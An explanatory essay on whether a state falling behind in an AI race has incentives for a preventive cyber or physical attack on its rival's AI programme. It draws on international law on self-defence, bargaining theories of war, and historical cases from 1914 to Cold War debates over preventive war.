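# Incentives for a first cyber-attack in an AI race between great powers

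## Preventive attack, preemptive attack and the AI race

An AI race between great powers is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems first and turn them into wealth and military strength. A state that expects to lose such a race may consider attacking its rival's AI programme before the rival succeeds. It could use missiles or saboteurs, but a cyber operation costs less and is easier to deny.

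A government might learn from its intelligence services that a rival may be two years from AI far better than anything its own country can build. Its advisers expect the lead to last, and they fear that the rival will use it to dominate world markets, outmatch their armed forces or break into the networks on which the country runs. The government could still damage the rival's AI programme now, but perhaps not in two years, so it must choose between attacking now and accepting the risk of living under the rival's lead. In this section, the country that expects to lose the race is called the state behind, and its rival is called the state ahead.

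Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in the volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that preventive attack is the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. He adds that the leading state might also attack to protect its lead.

### Sooner or first

A preemptive attack is one that a government makes because it believes an enemy is about to strike. Israel began the Six-Day War in June 1967 by attacking Egypt, which it believed was about to attack. A government makes a preventive attack when no attack by its rival is imminent, but fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, because the Israeli government feared that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, might build them later.

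*Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) covers both preemptive and preventive attack and distinguishes them only by timing. Preemption is a choice to strike first rather than second, and prevention is a choice to fight sooner rather than later. Real cases lie on a scale between the two. Mueller and his co-authors call any attack on this scale an "anticipatory attack", though a plainer name is a first strike. Anywhere on the scale, attacking is more appealing the more certain the enemy's own attack appears and the more the attacker would gain by moving first.

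Preemptive and preventive attacks require different intelligence. A government considering preemption needs to know the enemy's current plans, which a spy or an intercepted order may reveal. Prevention requires a forecast of what the rival will be able to do and will want years from now, which even the rival's leaders may not know. This forecast is harder still for AI because developers disagree about how the technology will progress.

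Officials and writers often fail to distinguish preemptive from preventive attack. *Striking First* records that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States government announced a doctrine of "preemption" that extended to threats far from imminent. Most writing on AI that uses the term "preemptive" also describes prevention. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a hypothetical nation that is permanently behind and can either wait or "preemptively hobble" its adversary's AI. The adversary is building AI but has no attack under way, so striking it would be preventive. True preemption could still occur in an AI race if a government came to believe that a rival was about to use its AI-assisted cyber forces.

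### What the law allows

The choice of word matters because international law treats preventive and preemptive attacks differently. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means a state must wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers read the article together with an older custom that lets a state act against an attack that is plainly coming. They take the test for "plainly coming" from the dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837.

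In December 1837 Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American vessel that had carried arms and supplies to rebels against the Canadian government. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later argued that such a raid required a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy accepted this standard, though the two governments never agreed on the facts. The case is an odd basis for a rule about preemptive attack. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) points out that the rebels had held Canadian ground for weeks and had shelled the mainland from it, so the militia were responding to an attack already in progress.

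In 2004 a high-level panel of the United Nations restated the customary rule that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel said governments should take more distant threats, such as a hostile state's work towards a nuclear weapon, to the Security Council. It reasoned that a threat that is not imminent leaves time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and that giving one state a right of preventive attack would give it to every state.

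An AI programme falls well short of the test of imminence. According to Marc Weller in Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), an attack is imminent only if the other side has readied its military hardware for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. Training a powerful AI system meets neither condition. The best legal argument for a state that is behind in the race is that its chance to act is closing. *Striking First* reports a proposal to allow an attack when the attacker is about to lose the ability to forestall the threat, as Israel arguably was before Osirak, but that proposal had not won wide acceptance when the study appeared. The Security Council could not authorise an attack on the United States, China or Russia either, because each holds a veto there. On the prevailing reading, a preventive use of force against the AI programme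 of any of the three would therefore be unlawful.

In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame holds that even preemptive strikes are unlawful without the UN Security Council's authority. Israel and the United States nevertheless both invoked self-defense under Article 51 for their strikes on Iran in June 2025. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) rejects that justification. The strikes of 28 February 2026 reopened the argument, and IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense* again treats the line between preemptive and preventive force as central.

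The historical record suggests that the law discourages preventive attacks without ruling them out. An attacker loses support if other governments regard the attack as illegal, and the target gains a right of self-defence if the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack. Lawyers still dispute when a cyber operation reaches that level. The prospect of losing political support can be enough to stop a government from striking first. In October 1973, Israel's leaders decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt for this reason, despite its military advantage.

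### What there is to attack

Modern AI systems are models: computer programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, the model's weights. Developers arrive at the weights by training, in which specialised chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers until the model performs well. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for its users. An AI programme, in the sense that matters to an attacker, is everything a country needs to do this repeatedly and better each time. It has six main parts:

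- Chips. A few highly specialised factories make the advanced processors. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million of them dedicated to AI.
- Data centres, the buildings that house the chips and connect and cool them.
- Electric power, both the stations that generate it and the lines that carry it.
- Staff, above all the relatively small number of researchers and engineers who know how to train the best models.
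- Model weights. These are the finished product in the form of a computer file, and whoever copies the file can run the model on suitable chips.
- Research knowledge: the algorithms, training methods and results of failed experiments, which exist partly in documents and partly in people's heads.

An owner who loses chips, buildings or power lines must build them again. Because weights and knowledge are information, a thief can take them while the owner keeps them, and an owner with backups can restore what an intruder deletes. Mueller's list of possible targets, in Kreps and colleagues, includes most of these parts and also the investors who pay for them.

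### Copying, damaging and destroying

Cyber espionage copies information. If the state that is behind steals its rival's model weights or methods, it catches up without disrupting the rival's programme. Cyber sabotage damages or degrades a system. It might corrupt a training run, disable a cooling plant or spoil research results so subtly that nobody notices for months. Physical attack covers missiles, explosives and the killing of key staff. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

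Espionage and sabotage both begin with hidden access to the rival's network, which can serve either purpose until someone finds and closes it. A defender who discovers an intruder may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder meant to steal or to sabotage. The intruder's government may do better by stealing, because an attack would wreck what it hoped to copy. Mueller observes that China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach a breakthrough first, then copy it and put it to use faster than the Americans.

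The methods also differ in how easily the victim can establish who was responsible (attribution). No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyber operation might stay secret or at least deniable, and a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear from threats of retaliation. Mueller cautions that an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much. He deliberately defines preventive attack more broadly than war, as any use of armed force or related means, including cyber-attack, to weaken a rival before a possible conflict. A state could thus make a preventive attack on an AI programme without intending a war, but the attack could still start one.

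### What "winner-take-most" claims

According to the winner-take-most claim, the first state to reach some level of AI will keep most of the economic and military gain. This level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In an ordinary technology race, the first to succeed gets a head start, but the benefits spread as others copy the invention, buy it or develop their own. The usual reason given for expecting AI to be different is that AI at this level could do AI research, so a small lead would speed up further progress and widen the lead.

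Winner-take-all is a stronger claim, under which the loser keeps nothing of value. Its military form is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin came close to making this claim in 2017 when he said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with his remark but disputes that falling behind is the real danger. To hold such an advantage over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to overcome that power's second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to make that possible against well-prepared forces.

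A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters to a government deciding whether to attack. Suppose the total gain from advanced AI is 100 units. A successful attack would restore an even split of 50 each, and a failed attack would leave the split unchanged. In either case, the attacker would lose 20 units through retaliation and reduced trade.

| Kind of race | Share of the state behind if it waits | Net gain from an attack sure to succeed | Net gain from an attack with an even chance |
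|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | −15 | −17.5 |
| Winner-take-most | 15 | +15 | −2.5 |
| Winner-take-all | 0 | +30 | +5 |

Attacking is never worthwhile in the ordinary race. In the winner-take-most race, it is worthwhile only if the attack is likely to work, because the state that is behind can still gain something by waiting. In the winner-take-all race, even an attack that may well fail looks worthwhile.

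Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, the state that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If capability jumps abruptly at some threshold and brings a decisive advantage, the motive to attack is much stronger. They don't settle which will happen. A government may have to decide whether to attack before anyone knows, and Mueller argues that this makes leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to peace than the facts about it.

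### The racers in late 2026

The two main competitors are the United States and China. Few countries produce models at the frontier, and Pruet and colleagues judge that if the next thresholds require far more resources, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind and Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5 per cent. Russia has little prospect of winning, but it has cyber and nuclear forces that could disrupt the race for others. Private firms build most of the leading systems. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of almost every country. An attack on the American programme would therefore fall largely on companies, whose security the government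 does not run and whose plans it may not fully know. Mueller considers China's programme to be under closer central control, and suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by an American company.

### On what the decision depends

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states could go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They treat the risk as dependent on several variables. The most basic is whether a declining state has anything to gain from fighting now, since a bargain would spare both sides the damage of war. Theorists of war say it can, because of the commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

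The incentive to attack first also depends on the power shift, the change over time in what each state could win by fighting. The size and duration of a lead in AI matter, as does whether the state behind sees it coming. If the rival's cyber capability is growing, that state may fear a near-term attack as well as decline. A government has to weigh these motives against the likely results of its own attack: how long a cyber operation would delay the rival's programme, whether the victim would identify the attacker, and how far retaliation might go. The balance will differ between Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Governments can also try to change it by agreement or by threat. Under the most debated proposal of recent years, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

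## Why a state that expects to decline may fight now

A government that expects its rival to pull ahead in AI seems to have a better option than attacking, which is to demand compensation while it can still do harm. The rival would have good reason to agree, since an attack would damage its AI programme. Political scientists have worked out why such a deal may fail even when both governments understand the situation perfectly. Their theory concerns armies, territory and economic growth, but its logic applies to any source of power. They call a state that is losing ground relative to its rival a declining state, even if it is growing richer or stronger in absolute terms, and they call the rival a rising state.

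### The bargain that both sides should prefer

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides could have avoided these losses by agreeing to the war's outcome beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. He imagines two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

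A deal is also possible when one side is stronger. A party with an 80 per cent chance of winning would insist on more than $60, while its opponent would gain nothing on average from fighting and so would benefit from any settlement that gave it something. Fearon calls the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting the bargaining range. It always exists if each side has some true probability of winning, leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and the parties can divide the prize finely. He considers these conditions plausible. If a prize is hard to divide, governments can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

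This result undercuts some familiar explanations of war, such as that no world government stops states from attacking each other, or that a government may expect to gain more from a war than it would lose. Even then, a settlement would leave both sides better off, so something must prevent them from reaching one. Fearon finds two convincing obstacles. The first is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. If both parties in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would demand $80 and no split could satisfy them both. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets.

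Better intelligence can prevent a war caused by misjudgement, but it does not solve a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that British leaders became more willing to fight in 1939 as they became more certain of what Hitler wanted. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, finds both misjudgement and commitment problems in a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on commitment problems.

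### Why the rival cannot buy peace

While the rising state is still weak enough to fear an attack, it would like to promise the declining state good terms forever in exchange for peace. Once it is stronger, it can demand better terms for itself, and no court or police force will hold it to the old ones. The declining state foresees this and gives the promise little weight, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

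A two-period model shows when this happens. It is a simplified illustration of the logic, different from the models that Fearon and Powell published. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 now and W later. W can be much larger than 1, because "later" stands for the whole future after the power shift. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ now and a lower probability p₂ later. War costs it c in either period. If it fights now, the winner keeps the prize for good, so fighting now is worth

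p₁(1 + W) − c.

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it now is the whole of the present prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is Wp₂ − c. The best peace on offer is therefore worth

1 + Wp₂ − c.

The declining state prefers war when the value of fighting exceeds the value of peace. The costs cancel, and the rest rearranges to

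W(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁.

The left side is what the declining state would lose in future because it had grown weaker. The right side is how much more it would gain today by receiving the whole prize than by fighting for it. War comes when even receiving the whole prize today would not make up for the future losses. The cost of war, c, drops out because the declining state bears it either way. If it fights now, it bears the cost directly. If it waits, it gets worse terms later, because the rising state can demand more from an opponent for whom war is costly.

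With W = 4 and p₁ = 0.5, the outcome depends on how far the declining state's chances will fall:

| Later chance of winning (p₂) | War now | Best peace | W(p₁ − p₂) against 1 − p₁ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 − c | 2.2 − c | 0.8 against 0.5 | War |
| 0.45 | 2.5 − c | 2.8 − c | 0.2 against 0.5 | Peace |

The war that follows from a fall to 0.3 is wasteful for both states. An even split in both periods would give each state 2.5 without a war. The deal fails because both states know that the rising state could later cut its rival's share of the future prize from 2 to 1.2 − c.

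The model rests on several assumptions:

- Both governments know all the numbers, and each values a gamble at its average result.
- The shift will happen unless there is a war, and a war now ends the dispute for good. An attack that merely delayed the rival would gain less.
- The rising state cannot bind itself, and it cannot pay more in the first period than the whole of the present prize.
- A later war remains a credible threat, which requires Wp₂ to exceed c. Otherwise the rising state could take everything later, and peace would be worth only 1 to the declining state.

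Between nuclear powers, the threat of a later war may well not be credible. The declining state would then compare p₁(1 + W) − c with 1. With W = 4 and p₁ = 0.5, it would fight only if c were below 1.5, and the losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed the value of the entire prize. This is a strong argument against deliberate, full-scale preventive war between such states. A government could still consider a more limited attack with smaller expected losses, but such an attack is also less likely to settle the dispute for good.

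Fearon's own model runs over an endless series of periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. Let q₁ and q₂ be the rising state's chance of winning before and after the shift, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that states give to the next period relative to the current one. The declining state attacks when

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, c is 1 and the rising state starts with an even chance, an increase to about 57 per cent is enough to cause war. If δ is 0.5, no increase would cause war, because the declining state cares too little about the distant future to fight over it.

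In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears that the rival will attack later. A state behind in the AI race could therefore have a motive to strike even if it were certain that the state ahead would never use force, because it would still expect to get worse terms in every negotiation over trade, alliances or territory. Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight now.

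### How large and how fast the shift must be

In Powell's model, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is how much more the rising state could secure by force in the next period than in the current one. The surplus is what the two states together save by not fighting.

He also assumes that the rising state can offer more than it can in the two-period model. It can credibly offer everything beyond what it could win by fighting, so the declining state might keep all the savings from peace. Adding those savings to the two-period model brings the costs of war back into the condition. War then requires W(p₁ − p₂) to exceed 1 − p₁ + c + k, where k is the rising state's own cost of war. If c and k are each 0.2, the right side is 0.9, and the states keep the peace even when p₂ falls to 0.3.

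Powell finds that patient states are sure to fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. That increase must exceed 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no increase is large enough to meet the condition.

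A slow shift in power is less likely to cause war because it gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. The two-period model captures this roughly through W, the value of everything that comes after the shift relative to what the states can divide before it. If W is 4, a declining state that now has an even chance of winning fights if it expects that chance to fall by more than 12.5 percentage points. If power shifts so abruptly that W is 9, a fall of 6 points is enough. If it shifts so slowly that W is only 1, even a fall to zero would not lead the state to fight.

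Concessions can also strengthen the state that receives them. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory and every gain improves one side's chances in a future war. The state giving up territory never fights if each concession changes the odds only slightly, because the stronger state takes slices that are each too small to fight over. War becomes possible when a single concession changes the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell finds that this change must be fairly large if war destroys part of what the states are fighting over. Pruet and colleagues draw a similar contrast between AI that improves gradually and AI that leaps ahead at a threshold.

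Powell also applies his comparison to preemptive attack. Where striking first brings an advantage, a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Thomas Schelling had described a related danger, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Powell argues that the cost of deterrence can separately lead to war, because a state that must pay for large forces indefinitely may prefer to fight if it expects removing the threat to cost less.

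Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that this line of theory explains why a war starts better than why it ends. If both states survive the war, they still cannot trust each other's promises. The objection applies strongly to the sabotage of an AI programme, because if the rival repairs the damage, the attacker must decide again a year or two later whether to attack, and the rival now expects it.

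### When the rival chooses whether to arm

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts on its own and everyone expects the shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can choose not to make. If that choice is perfectly visible, the threatened government can warn that it will attack as soon as the rival starts to arm. The rival believes the threat and does not arm, so there is no war.

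A state may hope to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this, so a lack of proof does not reassure it, and it may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units by attacking, but the attack would be certain to stop any secret programme, which would otherwise make it lose 50. On average, it gains by attacking whenever it puts the probability of such a programme above 40 per cent. If it attacks at 60 per cent, and its estimates are sound, four in ten of its attacks will mistakenly hit a country that had no programme, even though it reasoned correctly from what it knew.

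The rival cannot remove the danger by staying unarmed. If other governments became certain it would stay unarmed, they would stop attacking on suspicion, and the rival would again be tempted to arm in secret.

Debs and Monteiro applied their model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which led to a dispute over what the model could explain. David Lake, whose own account of the war they had challenged, replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. He said their main innovation was to include the delay between military investment and the strength it produces, which opens a window for attack. He wrote that the incentive to use that window depends on how much a war would cost, how well it would work and how uncertain the attacker is about its rival's military programme. In a guest post on the same blog, William Spaniel denied that imperfect information could explain the invasion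 if one treats each state as a single rational actor. He argued that a declining state can offer its rival concessions in return for not arming, and that Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the fighting began.

Spaniel's answer works only if the government making concessions can tell whether the rival is keeping the deal. A cyber operation also costs far less than an invasion. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that a government might launch one on weaker evidence than it would require for a war, if it believed the operation would work.

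Debs and Monteiro ask whether the rival is arming at all, while Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, consider how far its programme has got. In their model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons over many periods while another watches. The programme must clear technical hurdles, such as enriching uranium and building a workable device, and how long each takes depends partly on luck. The watching government sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached and sometimes learns nothing.

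If no agreement limits the programme and the feared shift in power is large enough, the watching government waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Waiting carries little risk early on, because a programme with several hurdles left is unlikely to succeed soon. The government may even benefit from waiting, since the rival accepts poor terms in the meantime, hoping for better ones once it has the weapon. The government attacks when it discovers that the programme has reached a late stage, or when it has gone so long without news that it no longer dares to wait.

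A government that goes years without news of a rival's programme may start a war because it wrongly believes the programme has advanced. Suppose that the programme has a one-in-five chance each year of completing its first stage, and had not done so when the government last had firm news. Without further news, the probability that it has completed the stage is 20 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two, 49 per cent after three and 59 per cent after four. A government that attacks once the probability passes one half would attack after four years. In about four cases out of ten, the programme would still be in its first stage.

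Bas and Coe attribute much of the difference between peaceful and violent outcomes to chance in when the programme advances and when the other state finds out. They also find that a technically capable rival may be less likely to obtain the weapon, because other governments grow suspicious sooner and attack more readily. Better intelligence makes mistaken wars rarer, but it can raise or lower the overall probability of war, depending on whether it makes an enforceable agreement possible.

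*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of an article, includes sabotage among the measures that could have unintended effects. One possible reason, based on the article's model, is that a government that has slowed a rival's programme has less reason to attack it, so it may tolerate the programme for longer and give it more time to succeed.

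### Levy and Copeland on decline

These models show when a preventive attack could be rational, but they do not measure how often decline actually drives states to war. The two best-known answers to that question differ sharply.

Jack Levy's "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War" (1987) treats prevention as a motive rather than a type of war. Leaders may feel the motive strongly or weakly, and it may combine with ambition, domestic politics or a quarrel over territory. It grows stronger when leaders expect a large decline, think a later war is likely and believe they could win now. A historian who calls a war "preventive" therefore still has to establish how much the fear of decline contributed. Fearon cites Levy's judgement that preventive considerations are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves, and he agrees. He writes that fear of Russia's growth made Germany's leaders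 much more willing to risk war in July 1914, but that this fear alone probably did not cause the war.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars are typically started by a great power that is militarily dominant but expects a deep and irreversible decline. Rising states have good reason to wait. Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning the resources that a state could later turn into strength. The most dangerous state is ahead in military power but behind in the other two, because it has an advantage now and little hope of renewing it.

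In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers also matters. If there are several, an attacker may have to fight many of them, so it needs clear superiority. With only two, it has just one opponent to defeat and might consider attacking even if it is only equal or somewhat weaker. An AI race in which only the United States and China can reach the frontier looks more like the two-power case.

The strongest evidence against the thesis that states fight because they expect to decline comes from states that attacked while they were rising. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but growing powers that went to war anyway. The models of Fearon and Powell imply that such states should have kept the peace and let their relative power increase. Copeland, however, counts Germany in 1939 as a declining power, since its leaders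 feared the long-term growth of the Soviet Union. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because a state can be rising against one rival and falling against another, or gaining power now but expecting to lose it in ten years. In an AI race, a country could likewise gain in industry and naval strength while falling behind in AI.

### Other responses to decline

A declining state usually has other choices besides fighting and submitting. It can look for allies, whose forces improve its chances in a later war. It can try to catch up by investing more or copying what the rival has learned. In the two-period example, raising p₂ from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough to keep the peace. It can also retrench by giving up distant commitments that cost more than they bring in, so that less remains in dispute. If W were 2 instead of 4, a fall to 0.3 would no longer justify war.

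These remedies have limits. The other side sees a new alliance as a power shift too, so allies may have to limit its strength or build it slowly to avoid provoking the attack they fear. A state would also have little time to catch up if the winner-take-most claim were right and a lead in AI widened quickly.

The rising state can also reduce the danger. Fearon observes that it may have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to the declining state. He sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. A transfer is worth more than a promise because the recipient becomes stronger and can defend what it receives. In an AI race, the closest equivalent would be a transfer of chips or model weights.

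A declining state that is unsure of its rival's aims can test them before deciding on war. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, it does this through limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to feign friendliness and so makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can learn enough this way to avoid preventive war even when the shift in power is large. War remains rational only when the state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. That exception could be serious in a race for AI dominance, where each government may already be convinced of the other's hostility.

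The rarity of war also counts against a simple link between decline and attack. States rise and fall all the time, as the dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* notes, and even large shifts do not always lead to war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since many pairs of states meet them and stay at peace. He compares explaining why a particular pair fought to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

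## The historical record of striking first against a rising rival

How often governments act on the preventive motive depends on what counts as acting. A government that fears decline may start a war, bomb a single building, sabotage a factory in secret, or discuss such attacks and do nothing. Historians have fairly complete lists of wars, but they learn about secret operations and abandoned plans only when archives open or officials talk.

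### Counting the cases

Fear of an imminent attack pushes states into war less often than is commonly believed, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter's "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995). Reiter found only three wars between states since 1816 that broke out mainly because the attacker expected its enemy to strike soon: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these had other causes. Reiter thought that leaders often hold back because appearing to be the aggressor would do them too much political harm, which was the Israeli government's reasoning in October 1973.

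Adding preventive wars raises the total considerably. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, 15 to 26 (19 to 33 per cent) qualify as preemptive or preventive, depending on how they are classified. Counting every war in which fear of decline played a part yields many more cases than counting only those in which it was the main cause.

Standard lists of wars include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they omit Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, which killed 11 people. They also omit governments that considered attacking and decided against it, so they cannot show how often fear of decline leads to an attack. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett recommends including such close calls when studying rare events. He applies the method to nuclear weapons, which states have used only twice, and finds twelve cases in which leaders used them, seriously contemplated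 it or might have considered it.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. They tested statistically which conditions made this more likely and found three: the two states had fought each other before, the country building the weapon was highly autocratic, and the two governments had divergent foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attacks. Other researchers later reran their data and code and reproduced the result for past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the judgements about what to count as a case.

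The conditions that lead a government to discuss an attack differ somewhat from those that lead it to carry one out. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explained in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that governments are more likely to discuss attacking a country if it is an autocracy, while an actual attack typically requires a history of violent conflict. Most of the attacks in their data took place during ongoing wars. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

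Governments have considered and abandoned more attacks on nuclear programmes than they have carried out. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Egypt had plans in 1967 to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but Washington did not agree. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the American government was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, until a diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

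These data also have limits. Secret deliberations are more likely to emerge in countries that declassify their records, so there may be Soviet or Chinese cases unknown outside those governments. Some wartime raids had little to do with stopping a bomb. Iraq, for example, attacked Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. A count of strikes on facilities also misses covert action, such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four states had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back nine national nuclear programmes.

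### Great powers and the closing window

Numbers of cases do not show what leaders believed when they decided. For the great powers, the documents often do.

**Germany, 1914.** The German general staff had watched Russia recover from its defeat by Japan in 1905. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later reported that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had urged a preventive war while Germany could still hope to win.

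Historians agree that these fears existed but disagree about what they caused. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted their country to become a world power and were ready to go to war for it. Copeland thinks they deliberately brought about a major war because they expected Russia to overtake Germany. Others think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gambled. He hoped that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without Russian intervention, but accepted the risk of a European war. Reiter classes the war as preemptive because of the rush to mobilise at the end of July. If Bethmann Hollweg was gambling, fear of decline made the German government less careful to avoid escalation in a crisis that had started over something else, rather than leading it to plan an attack.

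**Japan, 1941.** In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and had reserves for roughly two years. Its navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944 because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme. In November, the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told an imperial conference that within two years the armed forces would have no fuel and the ships would stop moving. He feared that Japan would become a third-class nation if it waited.

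Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold out until the Americans preferred a settlement. They did not expect to conquer the United States. The attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans less willing to settle. Monteiro and Debs class Japan as a growing power, but it was about to fall far behind the United States in naval strength, which worried its navy. The American embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also limited how long Japan would still be able to fight.

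**The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–54.** For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic weapons, and its officials knew the monopoly would not last. Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989) shows that in the years after the first Soviet test in August 1949, preventive war had more support inside the American government and armed forces than historians had realised. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force soon suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

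President Eisenhower also took the idea of preventive war seriously. A month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. But in late 1954 his administration adopted a policy that rejected preventive war.

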